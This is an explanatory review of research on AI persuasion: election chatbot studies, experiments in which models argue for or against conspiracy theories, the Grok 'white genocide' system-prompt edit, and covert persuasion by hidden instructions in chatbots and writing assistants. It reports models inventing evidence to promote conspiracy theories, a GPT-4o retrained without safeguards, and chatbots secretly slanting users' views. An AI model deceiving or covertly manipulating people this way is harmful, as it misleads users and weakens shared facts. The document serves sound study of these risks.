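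The falsehoods themselves don't seem to be what persuades people. When instructed to make up information, one model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are no more compelling than the truth. A model pushed to produce more and more facts probably runs short of accurate ones.

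### Three elections

Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change how people felt about candidates in real elections, in a paper that *Nature* published in December 2025. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two to three points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the change remained a month later. Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality.

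The effects were larger on people who initially supported the other candidate. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters by almost four points and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters by more than two. In Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections, the average shift was about ten points.

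Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which probably changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. This comparison makes the chatbots look more effective than they are, because people can shift on a scale of candidate support without changing their vote. A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale where 100 means firm support for Harris would still vote for Trump. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the experiments tested only overt persuasion of people who had agreed to listen.

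The chatbots were supposed to stick to facts, and most of their claims were accurate. But chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims, across countries and models. If rival parties used the same model, one party's voters could therefore end up worse informed than the other's, even if neither party intended to mislead anyone.

### Do rival campaigns cancel out?

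Many societies settle questions by contests of persuasion, including elections, referendums, lobbying and fundraising. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) warn that the outcomes could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI, so that a campaign could beat a rival that had a stronger case or more talented advocates. This would be a collective harm even if every conversation were honest, because a town voting on whether to close its main street, for example, would learn little from the result except which side had the better AI.

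One counterargument is that both sides will have AI. Stafford (2025) argues in *Language models are persuasive* that anyone a chatbot persuades in one direction will probably also meet persuasion in the other, especially during an election. If the two sides are equally persuasive and reach the same people, their effects on average opinion should roughly cancel.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which two AI campaigns compete for the same voters. The closest test is probably *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), in which 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, and in others a single copy argued for one answer, which was right half the time. The share of correct judgements rose from 63% to 70% with two copies and fell from 61% to 60% with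 one. Although the average barely changed with one copy, about half of the people who started with the right answer gave it up when that copy argued for the wrong one.

This is encouraging for equal access, but the conditions were favourable. Both advisers had reference material to cite, and people heard them side by side. In a campaign, a voter may hear the second side weeks after the first, or never. Many political disputes are also about values, where there is no correct answer against which to measure whether debate has improved people's judgement.

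Competition could also do damage without changing average opinion. The most persuasive systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study made about 22 claims per conversation. A resident who talked to one such system from each side would hear about 44 claims, about 13 of them inaccurate. Her opinion might not change, but she and her neighbours would have fewer facts in common.

Rivals may not even want to leave opinion where it was. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models a ruling group that needs a majority for its policies, can pay to shift public opinion, and does not know which policy it will want next. Let *p* be the share of the public that supports a policy, and *p′* the share after the group has intervened. With no rival, the group's best choice always satisfies

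|*p′* − ½| ≤ |*p* − ½|.

The group either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split. Suppose the mayor wants the street closed this year but might want the cars back next year. If 700 of the town's 1,000 adults favour closure, a reversal would mean changing about 200 minds, but if only 510 favour it, a reversal would mean changing about ten. A mayor with a cheap and effective persuader could therefore gain by keeping the town divided. Cheaper persuasion speeds up the movement towards an even split.

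A rival who might take office next complicates this, because the rival can sway a divided town just as easily. Each side then has a reason to push opinion far enough its own way that the other can't easily reverse it. Kunievsky finds that this can raise or lower polarisation, which here means only how evenly opinion is split. The model leaves out a lot, including voters who resist or talk to each other, but it gives good reason to doubt that two equally matched persuaders would cancel each other out.

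### Unequal access

If only one side has AI, its advantage per conversation is large. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of participants who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. If two campaigns each had 100 such conversations, the one with AI would win over about 16 more people, enough to decide a close local vote.

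Reach probably matters more than skill. AI's average effect of about 13 points is roughly one and a half times that of the elite debaters. If effects add up across conversations, debaters who held twice as many conversations as an AI system would have a larger total effect. But world-class debaters are scarce, and an AI system can talk to thousands of people at once.

AI cannot easily get people to start talking to it. Chen and colleagues separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and point out that most experiments skip the first by paying people to take part. When they included the cost of reaching voters, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but they judged that ordinary campaigning was still much easier to scale up. Covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use may not solve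 this problem, since *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that it had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) followed up with participants five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. One-sided access is therefore most dangerous in the last days before a vote, when there is no time for opinions to drift back or for the other side to answer.

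There is less evidence that whoever has the strongest system will win. More computing power brought modest gains and the small open model did well, which suggests that a campaign with a mediocre model and a good method could keep up with richer rivals. Those results come from models available by May 2025, and a larger gap could have opened since. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap AI persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded opponents.

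Even if campaigns had equal access to AI models, the companies that build them would still have a great deal of power, because they decide which positions the models will argue for. If a company blocked its model from arguing one side of a question, the other side could gain an advantage even if both campaigns had paid for the same product.

### Persuasion by evidence

Stafford denies that persuasive AI is bad news. If models change minds with evidence and argument, and psychological tricks and personal profiles add little, then people are responding to reasons, as they should. Stafford compares models to books, which can also be full of lies, and expects people to stop trusting models that mislead them.

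Much of this seems right. A chatbot that changes a resident's mind with true and relevant facts about traffic has persuaded her rather than manipulated her, and a town that knows more about traffic will probably make a better decision. The follow-up results also support Stafford's case. AI kept 14% of its original effect, while human persuaders kept 5%. One would expect AI's effect to fade faster than theirs if its long, fast messages had merely overwhelmed people.

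Stafford's argument is weak where it assumes that people will notice when a model misleads them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Listeners who can't tell they have been misled have no reason to withdraw their trust, so the correction Stafford expects would have to come from fact-checkers, journalists or the developers.

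It is also doubtful that this is persuasion in the full sense. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to inspect the reasons. A speaker can also sound convincing without arguing well. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) staged 192 debates between people and AI models on a British political topic. Human raters found the models the most persuasive, but the models did substantially worse under a formal system for determining the winner from the logic of each side's arguments.

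In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle writes that persuasion serves democracy only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A chatbot that argues only one side meets only part of this condition, even if all its facts are accurate.

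## AI arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If listeners can't tell when a chatbot is misleading them, it may be as persuasive when it argues for something false as when it argues for the truth. Conspiracy theories are a good test because most popular ones are false and an AI can argue either side. They can also hurt people who never believed them. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, writes that in 2020 the theory that 5G phone masts were spreading the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks on telecoms equipment in Europe and North America.

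### Talking people out of a theory

The first well-known experiments had encouraging results. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. People also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false.

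In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, formally warned readers about errors in its data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* lists inconsistent rules for screening participants and stray rows left by a code-merging error. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released that September cover 2,044 believers, down from 2,190, and still show a fall in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments.

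A newer replication with GPT-5.2, in *Just the Facts*, gives a better sense of how large the effect is. Average belief in the conspiracy theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with a fall of 1.4 points among people who chatted about something else. About 23% of the believers moved to the "false" half of the scale, so most still thought the theory was more likely true than not.

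Among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement from friends and family, the conversation still lowered belief by about seven points more than an unrelated chat did. Such conversations also reduced beliefs that threaten a group's shared facts or one of its minorities. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested them on 1,802 Republicans who thought there had been fraud in the 2020 election, and belief fell most among those who had been most convinced. Rand, in *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, reports that debunking these theories also made people who had disliked Jews somewhat more favourable to them.

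New conspiracy theories are harder to rebut because they spread while little is known. Within a week of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, half of Americans had heard the claim that it was staged, and 11% believed it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested debunking conversations in the days after that shooting and after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations reduced belief by about seven points compared with an unrelated chat, while a plain list of the known facts barely changed it. The longer-term evidence is mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had had the debunking conversations were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden, but the Kirk conversations had no detectable effect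 on beliefs about a later church shooting.

### Talking people into one

None of this shows that truth helped the AI persuade people, since it argued only against the theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested AI arguments for and against conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans.

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model restated it in one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it, then asked for the rating again. Choosing uncertain people made the comparison fair, because committed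 believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. An automated check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards. The second and third used the ordinary GPT-4o, and the fourth used four newer models with their usual safeguards. The instructions in the third experiment told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments, while those in the other three allowed it to invent evidence. The table omits one of the newer models, GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories.

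| Chatbot | Change in belief when arguing for (points) | Change when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

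Unless the models were instructed to be accurate, debunking conspiracy theories was not consistently more persuasive on average than promoting them. The two versions of GPT-4o shifted people's beliefs about equally in each direction. Claude was somewhat better at promoting theories and Gemini at debunking them. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, since it tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them.

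Models that made more false claims were not clearly more persuasive. About 41% of Claude's checkable claims in favour of the conspiracy theories were false, roughly half the share for Gemini and Grok, yet Claude shifted people's beliefs at least as much. The political experiments had similar results.

Participants in the first two experiments also liked the misleading chatbot better. They found its arguments stronger and more informative, and it seemed more collaborative, perhaps because it agreed with something they already partly suspected. They found both chatbots about equally unbiased. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose after either conversation, but slightly more after the misleading one.

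### Where truth does better

In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far, a difference that the averages don't show. Costello and colleagues think that promotion persuaded many people that a theory might be true, whereas debunking led a smaller number to stop believing theirs. The scale may explain part of the difference. The average starting belief was 55, which left more room to fall than to rise. Only people who started at 60 or below could rise by 40 points, while anyone who started at 40 or above could fall that far.

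The small increases could still matter to a group. An election can lose legitimacy if enough people come to think the count might have been rigged, even if no one becomes certain of fraud.

Arguing for the truth may make the least difference to an AI's persuasiveness when people are uncertain. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Arguing for the right answer made the AI more persuasive only when the participant was already very confident. Everyone in the conspiracy experiments was unsure, so this finding suggests that the AI would not have been more persuasive there when arguing for the truth. Convincing firm sceptics of a conspiracy theory could be much harder.

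Jones and colleagues also varied whether participants learned the right answer after each conversation. Those who did followed the AI 67% of the time when it was always right and 21% of the time when it was always wrong. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better. People seldom get such feedback in disputes over conspiracy theories, so they have little chance to learn which chatbot deserves their trust.

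### Correcting the damage

The increases in belief that the chatbots caused were easy to reverse. After a chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions, and which rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government controls behaviour with chemtrails, chemicals supposedly present in aircraft trails. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, and fell to 10% after the correction.

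Few victims of a real campaign would get such help. Participants were corrected within minutes by a system that had a record of exactly what each person had heard and information that the first chatbot was set up to mislead them. A journalist or election official trying to correct thousands of private conversations would have neither. The study also doesn't show how long the planted beliefs would have lasted without a correction, because leaving people misled to find out would have been unethical.

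### Telling the AI to be accurate

Preventing the false claims may be more practical than correcting them. In the third experiment, GPT-4o no longer had permission to invent evidence and was told to be both accurate and persuasive. This cut the effect of promotion from 11.9 points to 4.6, while debunking worked about as well as before. In political persuasion, greater persuasiveness had usually come with lower accuracy. Here, requiring accuracy made the AI less persuasive mainly when it argued for conspiracy theories.

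The instruction worked in two ways. First, in about 15% of the conversations meant to promote a theory, GPT-4o did not really try, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Second, when GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it had weaker material, and its effect was about 64% as large as the ordinary version's.

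GPT-5.2 behaved much like this without being asked. Although its instructions allowed it to lie, it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. In most of the rest it argued against the theory, and in about 16% of all conversations it openly refused. The people it was supposed to mislead ended up believing the theory 14 points less. Only 3.6% of the claims it made in support of the theories were false.

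This shows that a developer can release a capable model that resists such instructions, but the other three models, Claude, Gemini and Grok, complied in 88% to 97% of conversations. All four models now have successors, which may behave differently, and how often a model complies depends on choices its developer makes.

### What people pass on

A false belief does the most damage to a group when people pass it on. Suppose a chatbot convinces 100 people, each believer convinces *r* others on average, and those people do the same. As long as *r* is below 1, the number who end up believing is

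100 / (1 − *r*).

Suppose an AI convinces 100 people of a conspiracy theory, and each believer then convinces *r* others on average. If *r* is 0.5, the total number of believers is 200, and if *r* is 0.75, it is 400. Making believers more willing to talk can therefore do as much damage as convincing twice as many people at the start. If *r* reaches 1, the belief keeps spreading until there is no one left to convince. An experiment that counts only the first 100 believers doesn't measure this spread.

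In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. They counted a post as shared if the answer was above 50 out of 100. Nobody posted anything, because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories.

Debunking reduced the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2. Promotion had much less effect on posts. Claude and Grok each raised the share of posts in favour by just under nine points, but neither result was quite statistically significant. Gemini's effect was smaller still, even though all three models had changed what people privately believed. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking changed posts about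 three times as much as promotion did. The paper also gives a figure of 28 times, but that includes the many conversations in which GPT-5.2 argued against the theory it was supposed to promote.

The difference was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved towards the AI's position, so changes in belief cannot be the whole explanation. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about posting things that may be false because it can hurt their reputation. If this holds outside the experiment, a group has some protection that its members lack individually. People convinced by a misleading chatbot would mostly keep quiet, while those convinced by a debunking one would pass the correction on to friends who had never talked to an AI about it. Debunking could then have the larger overall effect even if both kinds of chatbot were equally common and persuasive.

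That is the best argument for using AI to restore agreement on facts, but a committed believer has little reason to seek out a chatbot that will disagree. Fear for one's reputation may also be a fragile protection, because it depends on what people think others believe. Someone who thinks most of her neighbours suspect the vote count was rigged has little reason to fear saying so herself. People can also act on a belief they never post about, for example by refusing a vaccine or staying home on election day.

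### What an accuracy rule misses

An instruction to be accurate helps only if the person running the chatbot wants it there or the developer has made it impossible to remove. FAR.AI's version of GPT-4o shows that retraining can remove a model's safeguards and leave it just as persuasive. Someone planning to mislead the public could use a model like that, or one that rarely refused such requests to begin with.

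Accurate claims can also mislead. In the first three experiments, most of what the chatbots said in favour of the theories was true. When ordinary GPT-4o argued for a theory, the quarter of conversations that scored highest for accuracy still raised belief by 11.5 points, about the same as the average. In what researchers call paltering, the chatbot could stress suspicious details, leave out context, or set two true facts side by side so that they seemed connected.

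Models can slant the facts even when nobody asks them to mislead. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 versions of AI models three facts for and three facts against a decision, such as buying a financial product. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with a goal, such as gaining customers. The models rarely left facts out, but when writing for the institution they tended to put the favourable facts first and choose wording that suited it, such as calling a maximum of $8,900 "just" $8,900. Depending on the model, a net 15% to 30% of statements shifted in the institution's favour. The study measured only the texts, so it does not show how much this slanting changes readers' minds.

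Fact-checking one of these summaries claim by claim would turn up few errors. To catch the slant, a safeguard would have to compare the overall impression a summary gives with what the full evidence supports, which is much harder to automate and, on political questions, much harder to agree on.

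## When a chatbot's owner steers its users

The company that runs a chatbot may slant what it says to serve the company's own goals. A campaign has to find voters and get them talking, but the owner of a popular chatbot already has people talking to it and can change what the chatbot tells all of them at once. Users of the social network X saw a clumsy version of this in May 2025.

### Grok and "white genocide"

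Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, where it replies in public to people who tag it. On 14 May 2025 it kept bringing up "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are the victims of a campaign of extermination. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then started discussing attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Engadget's *Grok gave X users its opinion on ‘white genocide’ in South Africa* (2025) describes the same change of subject in an answer about how often HBO had changed its name. CNN found a reply that changed the subject halfway through but was written in pirate talk throughout. The Daily Beast reported that NBC News had counted more than 20 such replies.

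xAI gave its explanation late the next day. Someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot and that users normally don't see. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and xAI called it an "unauthorized modification" that broke company policy. According to Newsday (2025), an employee made it at 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and, as SpaceDaily reported, to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

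People noticed because the remarks had nothing to do with their questions. The replies were also public, so anyone could compare them. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about white genocide. Chatbot answers normally vary, but these made almost identical points. Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and mistakenly made it appear far too often. If she is right, an edit that changed only the answers to questions about South Africa might have escaped notice for much longer.

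The incident shows how quickly an owner, or an employee acting alone, can reach a chatbot's users, but nobody measured whether the replies changed anyone's mind. Some of them argued the case badly. The HBO answer said that courts and experts attribute the farm attacks to general crime, and the pirate reply mentioned that the BBC calls the claim a myth.

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts another such edit, which X users discovered in February 2025. An update to the system prompt had briefly blocked Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, and xAI blamed an employee that time too. In July, two months after the company had promised better checks, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed another directive from its instructions. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University,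 said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts, which would help explain why these edits had such conspicuous results. Platformer also notes that Grok's answers have often contradicted Musk's politics, so owning a model evidently does not guarantee precise control over the opinions it expresses.

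A biased chatbot differs from a biased newspaper mainly in that more people may use the same one. When the town's residents all asked one chatbot whether the shops would lose trade, their mistakes stopped cancelling out. A chatbot's political lean would likewise push its users in the same direction. Competition between several chatbots limits this effect, but a lean too slight to matter to any one user could still affect the town as a whole.

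A chatbot may also lean to one side by accident. *IssueBench* (2025) measures how models lean on political issues when asked for help with writing. It uses almost 2.5 million realistic requests, made by combining 212 issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates based on real conversations. Its introduction gives the hypothetical example of a widely used model that tends to write negatively about AI regulation, which could turn its users, and in time the wider public, against regulation without anyone planning it.

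### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran a field experiment to find out what a more careful owner could achieve. They built their own chatbot platform, with web search and voice features like those of commercial products, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants who already used an AI could import a file of their preferences. Everyone used the ordinary version for four weeks to give habits and trust time to form.

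The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. In the covert group (1,422 people), the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's own view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It was to do this at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only after the conversation had turned to a topic such as jobs, taxes or poverty. The second group (1,106 people) kept the ordinary chatbot. The third (632 people) also kept the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

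Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is easy to bring up in conversations about work and money. Covert persuasion should therefore have been at least as likely to work on this topic as on any other.

The table gives the results in standard deviations, which compare a shift in views with how much people's views normally vary. It also gives the change in support on a yes-or-no version of one question. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

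| Method | Shift in views (standard deviations) | Shift in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is statistically borderline. It passed the researchers' planned one-sided test, but its confidence interval touches zero, and the one-point change in support could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

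About a factor of two in the tenfold gap comes from reach. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had met the topic at all, so Velez and colleagues gave all three groups an economics news story and a list of suggested conversation topics to create more openings. Even then, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. Others saw a mention so hedged that it hardly argued for anything. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assigned side argued by 51 percentage points, and dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on the people whom the argument actually reached:

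0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

This is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. One likely reason is length. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Repetition didn't make up for the difference, since participants whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their views shifted no more.

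Timing probably favoured the open conversation as well. People answered the questions right after it ended, whereas most of the covert group had gone at least a day without an opening for the topic. Among the 24% who did have an opening in the last day, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's 0.36. This is weak evidence, because these people may differ from the rest in other ways. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first covert effect was so small. Nobody therefore knows how much of the open conversation's effect would have lasted.

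### When users bring up the topic

Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants on the same platform to discuss social media with the chatbot. For about half of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. For the rest, it was supposed to give a balanced account. The slanted version moved views by 0.168 standard deviations (0.095 to 0.240), about five times the covert effect on basic income. The effect was 0.10 after three weeks, stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several more weeks, and was indistinguishable from zero after nine weeks.

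This persuasion was also covert, since the chatbot kept its instruction secret. But the chatbot did not have to introduce the topic, because the conversation was already about it. An owner who waited for users to ask a question and then slanted the answer would not have to introduce the topic either. The low figure for basic income may therefore be due more to the chatbot having to change the subject than to its hiding a motive.

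One of the more durable effects was on what participants thought scientists believe. Those who had used the slanted version were less inclined to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. Eight weeks later this difference was still about 0.1 standard deviations, while the effect on the overall index had shrunk to 0.06. The test was not preregistered and this was one question out of five, so the pattern could be due to chance. If it is real, a chatbot that misreports what experts think could leave a town's residents with a false picture of expert opinion after they have forgotten the arguments.

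Covert persuasion also has a downside for the owner. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the second group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them (by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations), and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 each). They trusted it no less, though, and sent about as many messages, perhaps because the researchers were paying everyone to have at least ten conversations a week. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. That risk is probably a weaker deterrent when the chatbot is built into a phone or an employer's software and leaving it takes effort.

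### From one conversation to an electorate

How far a population moves depends on how many people an argument reaches as well as how far it moves each of them:

population shift = share reached × average effect on those reached.

If 5% of voters have an open conversation that shifts their vote by 21 points, the total moves by 0.05 × 21, or about one point. In the town of 1,000 adults, 50 people would talk to the chatbot and about ten would change sides. Arguing openly with one voter in twenty would have about the same effect as arguing covertly with every voter for eight weeks.

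One point is a generous estimate, because the 21 points come from a chatbot that argued against whatever each person already thought. An owner promoting one view would push everyone the same way, and some users would already agree. Suppose 700 residents favour closing the main street and 300 oppose it. Of the 50 people the chatbot reaches, about 35 are supporters and 15 are opponents. It can win over about seven of the supporters by arguing against the closure, a shift of 0.7 points, or about three of the opponents by arguing for it, a shift of 0.3 points.

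The calculation also assumes that people vote before the effect fades. In the social media test, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks, which would reduce one point to about 0.6. In the experiments with expert persuaders, 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, which would reduce one point to 0.14.

The effect also depends on the topic. Opinions on basic income were unusually easy to change, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections. If an open conversation about a presidential candidate changed two votes in a hundred instead of 21, reaching 5% of voters would move the result by 0.1 percentage points.

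The 5% itself is a guess, because it depends on how willing people are to talk politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for the last week of September 2026. Elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and people asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. These look negligible, but they are shares of conversations, and one person has many. Participants in the field experiment averaged about 64 conversations in eight weeks. If each had a separate 0.51% chance of touching on elections, the share of people with at least one such conversation would be

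1 − (1 − 0.0051)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.28,

or 28%. The same sum for voting recommendations gives less than 1%. Both figures are too high, because political conversations must cluster among people who enjoy politics, and those people tend to be the hardest to persuade. Still, 5% over a campaign doesn't seem far-fetched.

The formula leaves out rival persuaders, who may cancel part of the shift, and people who change their minds, who may add to it by persuading their neighbours. Either effect could matter as much as any factor the formula includes.

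### Suggestions while people write

Writing assistants give an owner another way to reach people who are already thinking about a topic. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest saw a suggested continuation whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word. GPT-3 wrote the suggestions under a hidden instruction to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

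People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side, and their opinions also shifted towards its view in a survey afterwards. Of those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. Some people accepted suggestions to save time, but this can't be the whole explanation. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and even those who spent four to six minutes on their posts wrote more in line with the assistant. Only 30% of those whose assistant disagreed with them, and 10% of those whose assistant agreed, said that its suggestions were not balanced.

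Work on chatbots had similar results. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed political decisions with a model that had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant, without knowing which. Those given a slanted model moved towards its position, even when it went against their own politics.

In a larger follow-up, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested writing assistants on 2,582 people and five topics, including the death penalty and standardised testing in schools. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that attitudes moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. In the field experiment, open conversation moved views on basic income by 0.49 points, also on a five-point scale, and covert arguments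 moved them by 0.05. The comparison is rough because the topics and questions differed, but a hidden slant in the writing assistant seems to have shifted views about as much as an open argument did.

About 30% of participants in the first of the two new experiments accepted no suggestions, yet their views shifted too. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less than those of people who saw the arguments while typing. Users could inspect every suggestion, as in honest persuasion, but part of the effect probably bypassed their judgement of the arguments. If the reasons alone had changed their minds, the list should have worked about as well. About three-quarters still called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

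Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias before or after the task and that "nothing helped". So a label saying that an assistant may be biased would probably not protect its users.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked for the mechanism. They interviewed 19 people who had just written with a slanted assistant, replaying each person's session during the interview, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers normally begin by searching their memory for something to say. With the assistant, a suggestion often arrived before they had finished, and they switched to deciding whether they agreed with it. If they did, they built on it. The topics of the suggestions a writer had seen strongly predicted the topics of the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer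 had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

This would explain why people who reject a suggestion can still end up closer to its view. The assistant influences which considerations come to mind, so even a writer who disputes its point about crime is writing about crime. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might instead infer what they think from what they have just written.

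These experiments have the same weakness as most laboratory work, because researchers chose the topic, made the slant strong and measured attitudes soon afterwards. Few people would write about the death penalty unprompted, for example. But unlike a private conversation, a writing assistant can also influence people who don't use it, because they read what its users write. If half the letters to a town council came from people using the same slanted assistant, the council would take them for residents' independent views. Jakesch and colleagues add that developers may train later models on such texts, which would strengthen the slant.

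### Does laboratory persuasion carry over to the world?

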